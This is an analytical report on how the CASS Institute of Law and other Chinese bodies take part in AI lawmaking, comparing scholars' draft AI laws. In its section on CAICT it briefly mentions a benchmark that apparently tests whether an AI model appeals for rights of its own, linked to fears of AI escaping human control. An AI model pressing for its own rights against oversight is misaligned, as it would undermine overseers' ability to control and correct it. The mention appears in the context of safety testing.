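# The CASS Institute of Law among China's AI governance institutions

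## What the institute is and how a Chinese law is drafted

The Institute of Law of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) is a state institute for legal research in Beijing. It entered the debate on a national AI statute in August 2023, when a team led by Zhou Hui, one of its researchers, published the Model AI Law, a complete but unofficial bill. China still has no such statute. China's legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but the authorities have published no official draft, according to *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a Legal 500 guide for practising lawyers.

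The institute's parent academy, CASS, is directly under the State Council, China's cabinet, and has the rank of a ministry but none of its powers. Its staff do research in fields from economics to archaeology and advise the Party and the government. The law institute was founded in 1958, before the academy itself, and ranks one level below it as a bureau, the same rank as the departments inside a ministry. That rank helps its researchers reach officials, but it doesn't entitle them to vote on bills or issue rules.

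The institute's Cyber and Information Law Research Office handles internet, data and AI law. DigiChina's *Forum* (2023), a set of expert comments from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, introduced Zhou Hui as the office's deputy director. His undated chapter, *技术、平台与信息* (Technology, Platforms and Information), lists him in the same post, with the grade of associate research fellow. In it, Zhou argued that internet companies' advantages in technology and information can give them a kind of private power over their users. A June 2026 conference report by the news site Caixun (财讯网), *面向“十五五”的数字法学创新发展* (2026), lists him one grade higher, as a research fellow, the equivalent of a full professor. It also lists him as executive deputy secretary-general of the China Law Society's association for cyber and information law. It doesn't mention the deputy directorship, so it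 is unclear whether he still holds it. The association post may matter as much, since the society is the official body for legal scholars and the association's president, Jiang Wei, is also deputy head of the Supreme People's Court's advisory committee.

The institute's other prominent scholar on AI is Zhi Zhenfeng, a research fellow and chief editor of the *Blue Book on the Cyber Rule of Law*. Legal Daily (法治日报) identified him by those titles in a July 2026 interview, *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置*. Zhi favoured regulating AI field by field first and passing a unified law once conditions are ripe, whereas Zhou's team has been circulating a full bill since 2023. The two positions are compatible, since a model bill can be drafted before conditions are ripe for passing it. Neither man's view should be read as the institute's policy.

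Five other bodies come into the comparison:

- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.
- Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) is a university policy institute that studies AI rules in China and abroad.
- China University of Political Science and Law is a specialist law university in Beijing and the employer of Zhang Linghan, a prominent scholar of AI regulation.
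- Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed research laboratory that builds AI models and works on their safety.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the internet regulator, not a think tank: it writes binding rules and enforces them, and the other bodies here can only advise it.

### From the work plan to the vote

The AI law began in the government, though a bill can also begin in the National People's Congress. The Legislation Law governs the whole procedure, and State Council regulations add detail on the government's part.

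The first step is the State Council's yearly legislative work plan. Ministries propose projects, the Ministry of Justice compiles the list, and the State Council approves it. The NPC Standing Committee, which passes most laws between the yearly sessions of the full congress, issues its own plan. Both plans are statements of intent, with no penalty for delay. The State Council's plans for 2023 and 2024 both included sending an AI bill to the Standing Committee. *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025) reports that the project then gave way to more pressing economic problems. Outside scholars have no formal role in compiling the plan, but they can try to influence it beforehand by publishing articles, sending reports to officials, or finding a congress deputy willing to propose a law.

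Next, a lead ministry or agency writes the draft. This can be the regulator that would enforce the law, as with the draft law against online abuse that the CAC and other departments published for public comment on July 29, 2026. People's Daily (人民日报), in *以法之力共护清朗网络家园* (2026), described it as the country's first dedicated bill on the subject.

Academics can have the most effect at this stage, because the structure of the bill is still open. For technical bills, the Legislation Law allows the drafting body to bring in experts or commission a research institution to write the text. The drafting body chooses whom to ask. The CASS scholar Zhou Hanhua told DigiChina that a government office asked a team to work on personal data, and that the team delivered a draft law in 2005. The official effort then stalled until the late 2010s. By then technology and law had changed, and DigiChina found little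 of the 2005 text in the Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect in 2021.

The Ministry of Justice reviews the draft that the lead ministry sends. Its officials check the draft against existing law, circulate it to other ministries and the provinces, and try to settle any disputes. The ministry has legislation bureaus for this work. At a September 2026 press conference, vice-minister Li Mingzheng promised more legislation for emerging fields, according to Legal Daily's *为推进强国建设与民族复兴提供有力法治保障* (2026). Scholars can take part in the review if the ministry invites them to an expert meeting, or they can send comments when it publishes the draft. Li has also said that AI governance needs the participation of academia and research institutions, China Daily reported. But he named industry and the public in the same sentence, and he did not promise a role to any particular institute.

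The draft then goes to the State Council for approval. The premier and senior ministers discuss it at an executive meeting, and the premier signs the bill that goes to the legislature. Scholars have no regular part in this step, so any influence they have on the government's text must come earlier.

In the legislature, the NPC Standing Committee normally considers a bill at three sessions, called readings, before it votes. The committee usually meets every two months, so an ordinary bill takes at least several months, though one with broad agreement can pass after two readings. Between sessions, the NPC's Constitution and Law Committee, whose members are congress deputies, revises the text. The Legislative Affairs Commission, the Standing Committee's professional staff, does much of the detailed work. It collects opinions, consults experts and publishes the draft for comment, generally for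 at least thirty days. Scholars can ordinarily contribute at the invitation of the commission's staff or by sending a written comment, which anyone may do.

Some scholars have a third way to influence a law, because they hold legislative office. Zhou Guangquan, dean of Tsinghua University's law school, is also a vice-chair of the Constitution and Law Committee. In that position he takes part in revising bills that other academics can only comment on. MLex's *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach* (2025) reported his view that a comprehensive AI law was not urgent.

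The learned societies offer a less direct route. Xu Anbiao, a member of the same committee, became president of the China Law Society's legislation research association for a new term in November 2026. Legal Daily's *中国法学会立法学研究会第四次会员大会暨2026年学术年会在上海开幕* (2026) summarises his report to the members, in which he said that the association edits a policy bulletin to turn research into reference material for lawmakers. Zhou Hui's post in the sister association for cyber law may give him a similar channel, though the post is a much weaker position than a seat on the committee.

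The early steps probably matter most. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, called the State Council and the NPC the key gatekeepers for an AI law, but expected much of the policy-making and bargaining to take place within and between the ministries below them. If he is right, a scholar who first sees the bill when the Legislative Affairs Commission publishes it can hope to change little more than a clause.

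### Rules that need no vote

Most of the duties that Chinese AI companies now have come from departmental rules, which a ministry or agency issues itself, rather than from laws made through this process. The head of the agency signs the rules, and they require neither a State Council bill nor an NPC reading. They rank below laws and State Council regulations, and the agency must stay within the powers that those texts give it.

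All three levels now have provisions on AI. *E法同行 向上向海* (2026), on the CAC's website (中国网信网), lists a clause on AI in the Cybersecurity Law, duties for generative AI providers in the State Council's regulations on network data, and the CAC's continuing series of "small, fast, nimble" measures. Those measures contain the detailed rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and chatbots.

The CAC can issue rules alone, as it did in 2022 with its measures on security assessments for data exports. More often it issues them jointly with other departments. In April 2026 five departments issued interim measures on AI services that imitate human interaction, and in July the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security issued simplified privacy rules for small businesses.

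Sheehan reconstructed how the first AI rules were made. The CAC raised an issue with the Party leadership and, once it had approval, wrote the draft, often with experts from elsewhere, such as think tanks attached to the industry and science ministries. Other ministries co-signed the final text, which gave them a stake in enforcing it. His account dates from 2023 and covers three sets of rules, so it may not describe everything the CAC has done since. It does explain why a regulator's own advisers have so much influence. No second institution has to review and rewrite the draft before it becomes binding, and the people the CAC consults at the start are often the only outsiders who see the text while it is still easy to change.

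Everyone else must rely on public comment, which can change details of a draft. When the CAC consulted on rules for certifying exports of personal data, a Shanghai company with business abroad pointed out that the draft had no provision for renewal. The final text lets certificate holders renew if they apply six months before expiry, according to *法治之光点亮清朗之城 网络法治护航高质量发展* (Shanghai Observer, 上观新闻, 2026). The company submitted its suggestion at one of eight local offices that the CAC uses to gather opinions on internet legislation. These offices have collected more than 4,000 suggestions since 2025, according to People's Daily. A single successful suggestion that state media chose to report is weak evidence of how often public comment changes a draft.

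The difference between the two routes matters to the CASS institute because its best-known work in this field is a draft statute, which is most useful when one is being written. As long as the CAC governs AI through departmental rules, the bodies its officials call on for technical help have the advantage. Sheehan names CAICT as one that had worked closely with them. Zhi Zhenfeng told Legal Daily that the requirements on algorithm filing, transparency and security assessment should eventually move from departmental rules to a higher level of law. If that meant an NPC statute, more of the substance of AI regulation would go through the longer procedure, where legal scholars have more chances to be heard.

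### What a scholars' draft is

A scholars' draft, also called an expert draft, is a full bill written by academics as a reference for lawmakers. It has chapters and numbered articles but no legal force, and officials have no duty to adopt it, answer it or read it. The Model AI Law is a scholars' draft. DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) of the first version is labeled "Expert Suggestion Draft" and credits a research group working on the academy's own project on the ethics review of AI. In a note published with the text, the drafters offered it as a reference for legislative work and said a version 2.0 would follow.

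Scholars don't need anyone's permission to draft a law, so institutions other than CASS can publish drafts too. A group from several law schools and CAICT published a separate AI bill in March 2024, which CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated into English. In October 2026 Zhejiang University's law school and three allied institutes published another, as Caixin (财新网) reported in *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026).

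Some of these texts feed directly into the official work, according to DigiChina, and their influence is visible in the draft that the NPC publishes for comment. Others end like the personal data draft of 2005. A draft's standing therefore depends on whether an official body asked for it, whether its authors also sit in the official drafting group, and whether the government is still working on the law when the text is ready.

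The institute's influence on legislation is hard to prove. If an official AI bill one day contains a mechanism that also appears in the Model AI Law, the drafters may have taken it from Zhou's team, but they may just as easily have taken it from an existing CAC rule or the European Union's AI Act, which Zhou's team could also have read. The resemblance would be stronger evidence if the mechanism appeared first in the scholars' text and nowhere else, or if a ministry had enlisted the scholars to work on its own draft. Publication, press interviews and conference titles show only that the institute takes part in the discussion, not that it shapes the law.

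## What institutional records and outside surveys show about each body's role

The five bodies that can only advise the CAC and the lawmakers differ in which officials they reach and what they can offer them.

| Body | Answers to | Main output | Officials who use its work | Can it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAC | The Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission | Rules, filing systems, enforcement | Other ministries co-sign its rules | Yes, through departmental rules |
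| CAICT | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Model tests, standards, industry pledges | Its own ministry and the CAC | No |
| I-AIIG | Tsinghua University | Policy reports, international meetings | The State Council and the science ministry, through its dean, Xue Lan | No |
| China University of Political Science and Law | Ministry of Education | Legal research and advice | No particular office on record | No |
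| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government backers | AI models, safety tests, a risk framework | No regulator with a duty to use its results | No |
| CASS Institute of Law | CASS, under the State Council | Legal research, the Model AI Law | Lawmakers are the intended readers; no adoption on record | No |

### The regulator and its technical helpers

The CAC is directly linked to the Party leadership. It serves as the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Party body once chaired by Xi Jinping and now chaired by his chief of staff, Cai Qi, according to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* (2026). In August 2026 the commission called for faster legislation on AI, Beijing News (新京报) reported. This doesn't commit it to a single AI law, because the Chinese word for legislation, *lifa*, can also cover departmental rules, and the CAC's website uses it for the agency's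 own measures.

The interim measures on generative AI show how the CAC makes a rule binding. A CAC office meeting approved them on May 23, 2023, and six other departments consented. The heads of all seven bodies signed the published text in July, and the measures took effect on August 15.

Companies feel this power mainly through the algorithm registry. A company whose algorithm could sway public opinion or mobilise people must tell the CAC how it trained and uses the algorithm, and must assess its security. Sheehan found in 2023 that some companies had to make more than five filings for a single app, one for each algorithm. Later rules reused the registry for synthetic media and chatbots. By April 2026, lawyers at the firm Han Kun judged in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026) that the regulatory system had basically taken shape. An AI statute would therefore cover a field that the CAC already regulates.

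When CAC officials first met companies to discuss their filings, they reportedly "displayed little understanding of the technical details", and the companies' representatives resorted to metaphors. The agency has since gained more expertise through its subordinate bodies. In 2025, two of them, the standards committee TC260 and the cybersecurity centre CNCERT, published a broad framework of AI risks, including loss of human control. TC260 is now turning the framework into technical standards.

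CAICT also does part of this technical work. Its parent ministry co-signs the CAC's AI rules and supports them through subordinate bodies that set standards and run tests and certification. Sheehan's 2023 study identified CAICT as particularly influential among think tanks. Technical bodies have a say in what the law requires in practice, because a legal duty to assess a model's security depends on decisions about what to ask the model and which answers fail.

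CAICT's testing platform, Fangsheng, checks AI models' output for gender bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality". One of Fangsheng's benchmarks also appears to test whether a model appeals for rights of its own, according to *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* (2024), a study by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The study links that test to worries about AI escaping human control.

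CAICT also has a leading role in the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which brings AI companies together under the industry ministry's guidance. CSET's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* dates its founding to October 2017, with the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planning agency, in a leading role. In December 2024 the alliance published safety commitments signed by 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. But CAICT can't make companies keep taking part. DeepSeek was missing from a second round in July 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025).

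Zhang (2025), in *Navigating the In‐Between Space*, attributes CAICT's influence to its position between officials, companies and academics, who would otherwise have less contact with one another. Zhang calls such an institution a "boundary broker" and applies the same term to Tsinghua's Centre for International Security and Strategy, led by former vice foreign minister Fu Ying. CAICT belongs to a ministry and Fu's centre to a university, and Zhang finds that their different relationships with the government give them somewhat different kinds of influence. Fu's centre has held long-running talks with American think tanks on AI and national security.

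Shanghai AI Laboratory has first-hand knowledge of frontier models because it trains its own. Its OpenCompass platform compares models on a large set of benchmarks, and its SALAD-Bench tests models for risks such as helping with biological or chemical weapons. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a framework for managing frontier AI risks. They also published an evaluation of Chinese and foreign models, for which the laboratory used software from the UK's AI Security Institute.

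None of this makes the laboratory a regulator. Paul Triolo, who attended Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, considered it perhaps the most technically capable evaluator in China. In Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of reports for the Asia Society, he found little public evidence, though, that it has legal authority to demand access to other developers' models before release or that its results automatically affect regulatory approval. The laboratory also develops models that compete with the ones it might evaluate, which would be awkward for an independent examiner.

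### Universities and their advisers

I-AIIG's access to government depends heavily on its dean, Xue Lan. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes him as an important external adviser to the State Council. He also chaired a Ministry of Science and Technology advisory committee that published ethical norms for AI in 2021, including a call to keep AI under human control. Although the norms were not binding, Sheehan's 2026 essay credits the ministry's expert committees with principles that later influenced the wording of major documents, such as China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

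The institute studies foreign rules and recommends policies for China. It also does a good deal of unofficial diplomacy, running an international forum on AI governance and joining talks between Chinese and foreign experts. Triolo saw a division of labour in which Shanghai builds the tools for testing models while institutes in Beijing work out which risks matter and how to govern them, though the division isn't strict. He listed maturity models, which grade how well an organisation handles safety, as Tsinghua's work, but a researcher from Shanghai AI Laboratory presented on one at a workshop during the same conference.

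The evidence on China University of Political Science and Law is more about one professor, Zhang Linghan, than about the institution. Sheehan named her among the most notable scholars in China's AI governance debates, and she also co-wrote the March 2024 scholars' draft. He did not identify an office she advised or a clause she wrote, and he did not describe a separate role for the university.

A legal scholar doesn't necessarily need a formal post to influence a CAC rule. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) reconstructs a case in which scholars without such a post contributed to a binding rule through their research. Chinese sociologists had studied how delivery platforms' algorithms set couriers' routes and deadlines. In 2020 a magazine article that drew on their work caused a public outcry. Within a year the CAC's draft rules on recommendation algorithms included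 protections for such workers, and the final text covers fair pay and rest. No outside survey has traced a comparable path from the CASS law institute to an AI rule.

The institute is formally closer to the State Council than a university is, because its parent academy reports directly to the council. But I-AIIG's dean personally advises the State Council and has chaired a ministry's committee, and CAICT has joint projects with the regulator. The institute's comparable credential is the Model AI Law.

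### A safety network without a CASS member

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of Chinese institutions that acts as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. It debuted publicly in February 2025, alongside the AI summit in Paris. As of 2025 it had no dedicated staff and no budget of its own, and its listed address and phone number were Tsinghua's.

The network's main job has been to represent China abroad. Singer and colleagues saw few signs that it would test models or take on other regulatory work at home. But they thought its leading figures might be influencing China's leaders, and pointed to an April 2025 Politburo study session that warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI. That evidence is suggestive at best, because China's leaders were already listening to several of those figures before the network existed.

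Its place in the government is still unclear. Sheehan heard from contacts that it sits under the NDRC, although it isn't formally part of the government. The NDRC has become more important in AI policy generally. After ChatGPT appeared, the leadership apparently asked it to coordinate AI policy across ministries, and since mid-2023 it has been listed second on key regulations. *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026) reported that the NDRC was also among the five departments behind the measures on human-like AI services that took effect on July 15, 2026. An institute that wants to influence an AI law may therefore need to be heard by the NDRC as well as the CAC.

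No CASS body appears on the network's published lists. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) took eight names from the network's website at launch:

- Tsinghua University
- Peking University
- CAICT
- Shanghai AI Laboratory
- Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
- Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- China Center for Information Industry Development
- Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences

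The last of these belongs to the natural sciences academy, CAS, which is separate from CASS. The Institute for AI International Governance's notice of July 22, 2026, *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), gives the same eight names. But it presents them as founders and introduces them with the word "including", so it doesn't rule out other members or ones that joined later.

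Membership in the network is a poor measure of influence. The China Center for Information Industry Development, which does industrial research for the industry ministry, is a member even though Singer and colleagues considered it a small player in international AI policy. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance is not a member, although its director, Zeng Yi, is one of the network's named experts. Most members are technical and policy bodies, so a law institute's absence is unsurprising.

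### What the surveys were looking for

In 2024, IAPS systematically reviewed open sources for government-linked Chinese institutions doing work similar to that of the American and British safety institutes, namely technical research, standards and international cooperation. Its five most promising candidates were CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory, TC260, I-AIIG and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The review would have found the CASS institute if it were important in model testing, so the institute's absence from the list is good evidence that it is not a leading body for that kind of work. The absence is hardly evidence about the institute's role in legislation, which was not one of the review's criteria.

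Carnegie's 2025 study of CnAISDA used richer material, including dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Party documents, but it examined how one network came about and who gained from it. Zhang's article is narrower still. It covers two think tanks chosen in advance, so it can show how CAICT works but not that CAICT matters more than an institute it did not study.

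Sheehan's 2023 study comes closest to showing who shapes Chinese rules. He broke the finished regulations into their terms and requirements and looked for the source of each. The think tanks he singled out do not include the CASS law institute. He named one CASS scholar, Sun Ping, but did not say which of CASS's many institutes she belonged to. If the law institute had been a main source of those early CAC rules, he should have had a fair chance of finding it.

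Sheehan's 2023 paper could not have covered much of the institute's best-known work. It was published on July 10, a month before the Model AI Law appeared. It also covered only documents that dealt mainly with AI or algorithms, which excluded the Personal Information Protection Law, a law CASS scholars had earlier tried to draft. The 2024 sequel came out after the Model AI Law, but it examined CAC rules from 2021 and 2022.

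Sheehan's 2026 essay is more recent and covers more of the government, but it is a guide to possible partners for American diplomats. He matches ministries to topics, suggesting the CAC for talks on mandatory testing and the NDRC for talks on AI policy as a whole. He warns that parts of the essay are informed speculation and that his charts of the bureaucracy are incomplete. He mentions no CASS body, which is unsurprising because a scholar who drafts model statutes is not an obvious negotiating partner on AI testing. He also observes that the Chinese experts best placed to talk to Americans often have little power at home, so a body's visibility abroad can be a misleading sign of its influence.

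The same few people wrote several of these studies, so the studies should not be counted as independent evidence against the institute. Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest wrote the IAPS study, then wrote the Carnegie study with Scott Singer, and the AI Frontiers article is largely a shorter version of that study. Sheehan wrote three of the other works and commented on drafts of the Carnegie study. These writers know the field well, so their agreement about CAICT and Tsinghua carries weight, but their silence about the CASS institute is weaker evidence because they were mostly interested in frontier safety and the CAC's rules.

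### The institute's ties to the CAC

A signed commentary explaining a new rule for the CAC, or a seat on a CAC advisory panel, would show a working relationship between the institute and the regulator. A few web searches found neither for the institute's AI scholars, and a search of news reports on Zhi Zhenfeng also found nothing. These searches were too few to rule out a direct tie. A regulator can also consult scholars privately or ask them to comment on a draft, which may leave no public record.

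Zhi has defended the CAC's approach. In his July 2026 interview with Legal Daily, he said that departmental rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI had dealt promptly with new problems. Part of his case for regulating field by field is that such rules can be more precise than a broad law, which may end up stating only general principles. These views don't show that he has advised the CAC, though they might make him welcome there as an adviser.

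Legal Daily also introduced him as a recipient of the State Council's special government allowance, a stipend that the state awards to accomplished specialists in many fields. It is not a post like Xue Lan's, and it gives the holder no part in drafting rules or advising the cabinet.

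## What the competing draft laws show about alliances and disagreements

Zhou Hui's team has published four versions of the Model AI Law, with co-authors and hosts from well outside the CASS Institute of Law. Two other groups of academics have written their own full bills. The state-run newspaper Global Times reported in March 2024 that scholars in China usually offer two or three competing drafts before an important law passes.

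### Four versions of the Model AI Law

Version 1.0 came out in August 2023 with 73 articles. It proposed a national AI regulator and a "negative list" of AI products and services that would need a government permit. Providers of anything not on the list would only have to file information about it.

Version 1.1 followed on September 7, 2023. The law firm Akin's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023), mentions safety and the division of duties and liability. Version 1.0 already covered those subjects, so version 1.1 probably changed only details. *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, cites a copy on the law institute's website, so the institute was at least willing to host the text.

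Version 2.0, published on April 16, 2024, changed more. Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024) highlighted the draft's new provisions on open-source AI and intellectual property. Qiheng Chen had pointed out in DigiChina's forum that version 1.0 made no allowance for open-source models, whose developers may lack the money for ongoing compliance.

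Zhou described other additions in a symposium published the next month, *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (Yang, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). They included an expert committee on AI ethics, tax credits for spending on safety, and special AI zones whose host cities would have more freedom to govern the technology. Version 1.0 required every provider not on the negative list to file within ten working days of launch, but version 2.0 requires this only of providers with more than a certain number of users.

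In *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, dated June 28, 2025, Zhou, Cao and colleagues describe a liability "safe harbor" for generative AI, protection for whistleblowers, new rights for users, and tax incentives for smaller companies. They also propose checking new and existing laws against changes in AI technology and its risks. A single web search found no later version, but one may exist.

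Every revision has kept the permit system, but versions 2.0 and 3.0 each gave companies more help and relief. The March 2024 scholars' draft similarly emphasized industry, but it appeared only a month before version 2.0, probably too late to influence it much.

### The people behind the drafts

Version 3.0 lists 30 authors without affiliations, so the list alone doesn't show how many come from CASS, CAICT, universities or companies. Six can be identified by affiliation with reasonable confidence. One is Zhou, from the CASS law institute. The other five names match the five on the paper by Wang and colleagues, which gives affiliations. Three were at universities (the University of Hong Kong, Guangzhou University and Tongji University), one was a data protection officer at the company Dreamsmart Group, and one worked for the customs administration. Some of these names are common in China, but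 all five are unlikely to appear on the same list by chance. The affiliations of the other 24 authors are still unknown, and some may well be from CAICT or CASS.

MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) reported that version 2.0's drafters came from 20 academies and universities and one company, and that they included government advisers on AI legislation. The advisers' involvement is weak evidence of influence unless one knows who they were and which office they advised.

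Three of the team members named on version 3.0, Zhou, Xu Jiujiu and Zhu Yue, had worked together before the bill existed. They published a book on AI governance in 2021.

CASS launched version 2.0 with the Internet Society of China, an industry association, and several universities, including Tsinghua, Tongji and Shanghai Jiao Tong. Global Times named Tsinghua but not Xue Lan's institute there, I-AIIG, so the launch doesn't show that the institute supported the bill. An institution can also co-host a conference on a draft without agreeing with its articles.

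The March 2024 scholars' draft had a smaller team. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China*, list seven drafters from seven institutions:

- Zhang Linghan, China University of Political Science and Law
- Yang Jianjun, Northwest University of Political Science and Law
- Cheng Ying, CAICT
- Zhao Jingwu, Beihang University
- Han Xuzhi, East China University of Political Science and Law
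- Zheng Zhifeng, Southwest University of Political Science and Law
- Xu Xiaoben, Zhongnan University of Economics and Law

The group didn't formally name a lead author, but Zhang is the best candidate because she comes first on the list and Global Times called her one of the draft's leading scholars. Her university's role is harder to establish. Zheng described the draft as the joint work of seven schools but named only China University of Political Science and Law, while an institute at East China University of Political Science and Law published the text on its WeChat account.

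None of the seven is on the author list of version 3.0, but they know Zhou's work. Six of them and Zhou contributed to the May 2024 symposium in Beihang's social science journal, where Yang Jianjun cited Zhou's 2021 book. Zheng noted that both bills build their chapters on promoting AI around algorithms, computing power and data. Each contributor signed a separate piece, so the symposium was not a joint position.

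These links are evidence that the institutions have contact with each other, but not that they endorse the drafts. Cheng's name on the March draft doesn't make it the policy of CAICT or its parent ministry, and a co-author who works for the customs administration doesn't commit that administration to the Model AI Law.

Zhejiang University's draft seems to come from a different circle. Press reports name Sun Xiaoxia, who presented the theory behind it, and Li Wenlong, one of its drafters. Neither is on the other two drafts' author lists. The university launched the first version on September 24, 2026, three weeks before Caixin's report on it. According to Red Star News' *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (红星新闻, 2026), the team spent nearly half a year on the text and cut it from 174 articles to 99. It also visited more than 20 companies and held discussions with ministries that the newspaper didn't name.

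While writing the national bill, the team also worked on two draft regulations for the city of Hangzhou. The Hangzhou work may give the team a more direct route into lawmaking than a national bill with no official sponsor, though only at the city level.

### What would need a permit

The two older groups disagree most clearly about who should regulate AI and whether a company should need permission in advance.

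| Draft | Main regulator | What needs a permit | What must be filed or registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model AI Law 1.0 | National AI Office | Products and services on the negative list | All other AI that a provider offers |
| Model AI Law 2.0 | A single national AI authority | Activities on the negative list | Services off the list with enough users |
| March 2024 scholars' draft | Existing departments, each in its own field | Only what other laws or regulations require | "Critical AI" and anything other rules require |

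Under version 1.0, a company that wanted to train a large chatbot and offer it to the public would first check whether the chatbot was on the negative list. If it was, the company would need a permit before starting research and development, not just before launch. Article 25 would require the company to be a legal entity established in China with a Chinese citizen in charge. The company would also need specialist safety staff, an ethics review system and an emergency plan.

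The regulator would check the application within ten working days and normally decide within 45 days of accepting it, with a possible ten-day extension. A company that went ahead without a permit could be fined up to 4% of its previous year's revenue. (The article setting this fine cites the wrong article for the ban, one sign that this was an early draft.) If the chatbot were not on the list, the company could launch it first and file afterwards.

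The system's effect therefore depends on what is on the list, which the bill leaves to the regulator. Article 23 requires the regulator to consider AI's importance to the economy and society and the harm that an attack or misuse could cause, but it gives no examples. In DigiChina's forum, Mingli Shi warned that a long or vague list could still hold back the technology. The regulator would have to publish the list at least six months before the law took effect, which would give companies some notice, but the legislature might still have to vote on the law without seeing the list.

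Under the March 2024 draft, the company would not need a permit for the chatbot unless another law or regulation required one, but it would have to assess the risks before launch. The authorities could then classify the chatbot as critical AI, a category that includes large foundation models (general models that other products build on), AI used in critical infrastructure, and AI with a major effect on people's life, freedom or dignity. If they did, the company would have to register within seven working days of being notified, and it would then need a dedicated security unit and a yearly risk assessment.

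Wang and colleagues describe this as a move away from restrictive barriers to entry. Their comparison of the two bills is useful, but they probably helped write the Model AI Law, so it isn't independent.

Foreign companies would also have an easier time under the March draft. One of its drafters, Xu Xiaoben, told Global Times that it adds no obligations for them beyond existing foreign investment rules. Under version 1.0, a foreign company would need a Chinese entity with a Chinese citizen in charge to get a permit for anything on the negative list.

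The Zhejiang draft would not rely on a fixed list of risky products. Regulation would depend on whether a system suits the task it is given, judged on three scales:

- four levels for what the system can do on its own
- four levels for how reliable its judgement is
- three levels for how seriously the task affects people

Sun gave the example of medical imaging, where an AI system may read many scans quickly and still be a poor choice for handling a difficult diagnosis alone. Under this approach, the chatbot company would have to assess a particular version for a particular use, and assess it again when either changed. The draft also bans some uses.

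Press coverage of the launch describes graded conditions for entering the market but doesn't identify a regulator or say where a permit would be needed. The scholars Caixin interviewed said the draft responds to companies' complaints about too many procedures before launch, so its drafters probably don't want a broad permit system. The approach depends on testing a system's "cognitive maturity", and Sun acknowledged that the team still has to work out how to do that.

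Zhejiang's second version, released on November 7, 2026, deals with AI agents that act for a user. In *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版*, Yang Feng (杨峰, 2026) explains the rules using food delivery as an example. A user who asks an agent to compare the prices of two restaurants has not authorised it to place an order. The user's consent also doesn't oblige a delivery platform to give the agent access. But if the platform has already opened its ordering interface to its own or other companies' agents, it can't refuse an agent merely because it belongs to a competitor. The permit rules in the two older drafts were not written for cases like this, where a private company controls access.

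### What a National AI Office would mean for the CAC

Under version 1.0, the National AI Office would write AI rules, organise standards and testing, handle complaints and investigate violations. The CAC already does much of this for the AI services it regulates. The office would apparently take over filing as well, because Article 44 of the Chinese text requires filings to go to the *zhuguan jiguan* (competent authority), the term Article 12 uses for the National AI Office. In that case, the CAC would lose its algorithm registry, or at least control of it.

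The CAC would keep some of its authority. Article 12 leaves other departments with their existing responsibilities, and the bill refers companies to existing national regulations on security assessments and the labelling of synthetic media. The CAC's own rules could therefore remain in force under a new regulator.

That arrangement might also defeat the purpose of the office. The drafters wanted to prevent what Chinese officials and scholars call "nine dragons governing the water", in which several agencies claim authority over the same subject. Shi argued in DigiChina's forum that the office would need concrete powers and that existing agencies would have to give up some of theirs. She cited as a precedent the Personal Information Protection Law, which made the CAC the coordinator for privacy but left enforcement divided among several ministries.

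DigiChina's commentators interpreted the office as a new agency, but the bill doesn't settle where the office would be placed. The government could in principle give the role to the CAC, which would increase the CAC's power.

Zhou has kept the idea of a single regulator. His May 2024 account of version 2.0 again justified it by the "nine dragons" problem, but referred to an "AI authority" and didn't mention a National AI Office. That wording would make it easier to choose an existing agency. In a December 2024 lecture, he still listed a designated authority and the negative list among the bill's innovations, according to Nanchang University's law school (2025). It is less clear whether version 3.0 keeps a single regulator. The published summary by Zhou and colleagues keeps the negative list but refers to "technically capable supervisory bodies", in the plural.

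The March 2024 draft rejects a single regulator. Each department would supervise AI in its own field, under a national coordination mechanism, and the CAC would keep its present role. Cheng Ying made a related argument in the symposium, citing a British white paper's view that general-purpose models cover too many fields to fit within one regulator's remit. She also wanted the law to leave room for later reform of the coordinating body.

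This arrangement would also suit CAICT's parent, the industry ministry, which could lose part of its authority to a National AI Office. CASS regulates nothing, so Zhou's team could propose the office without reducing its own academy's authority. These interests may not explain the two designs, however. Nothing in the drafts or the drafters' statements shows that the ministry asked for the March design, and the other six drafters came from universities with no obvious stake in the matter.

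### Whether China needs a single law now

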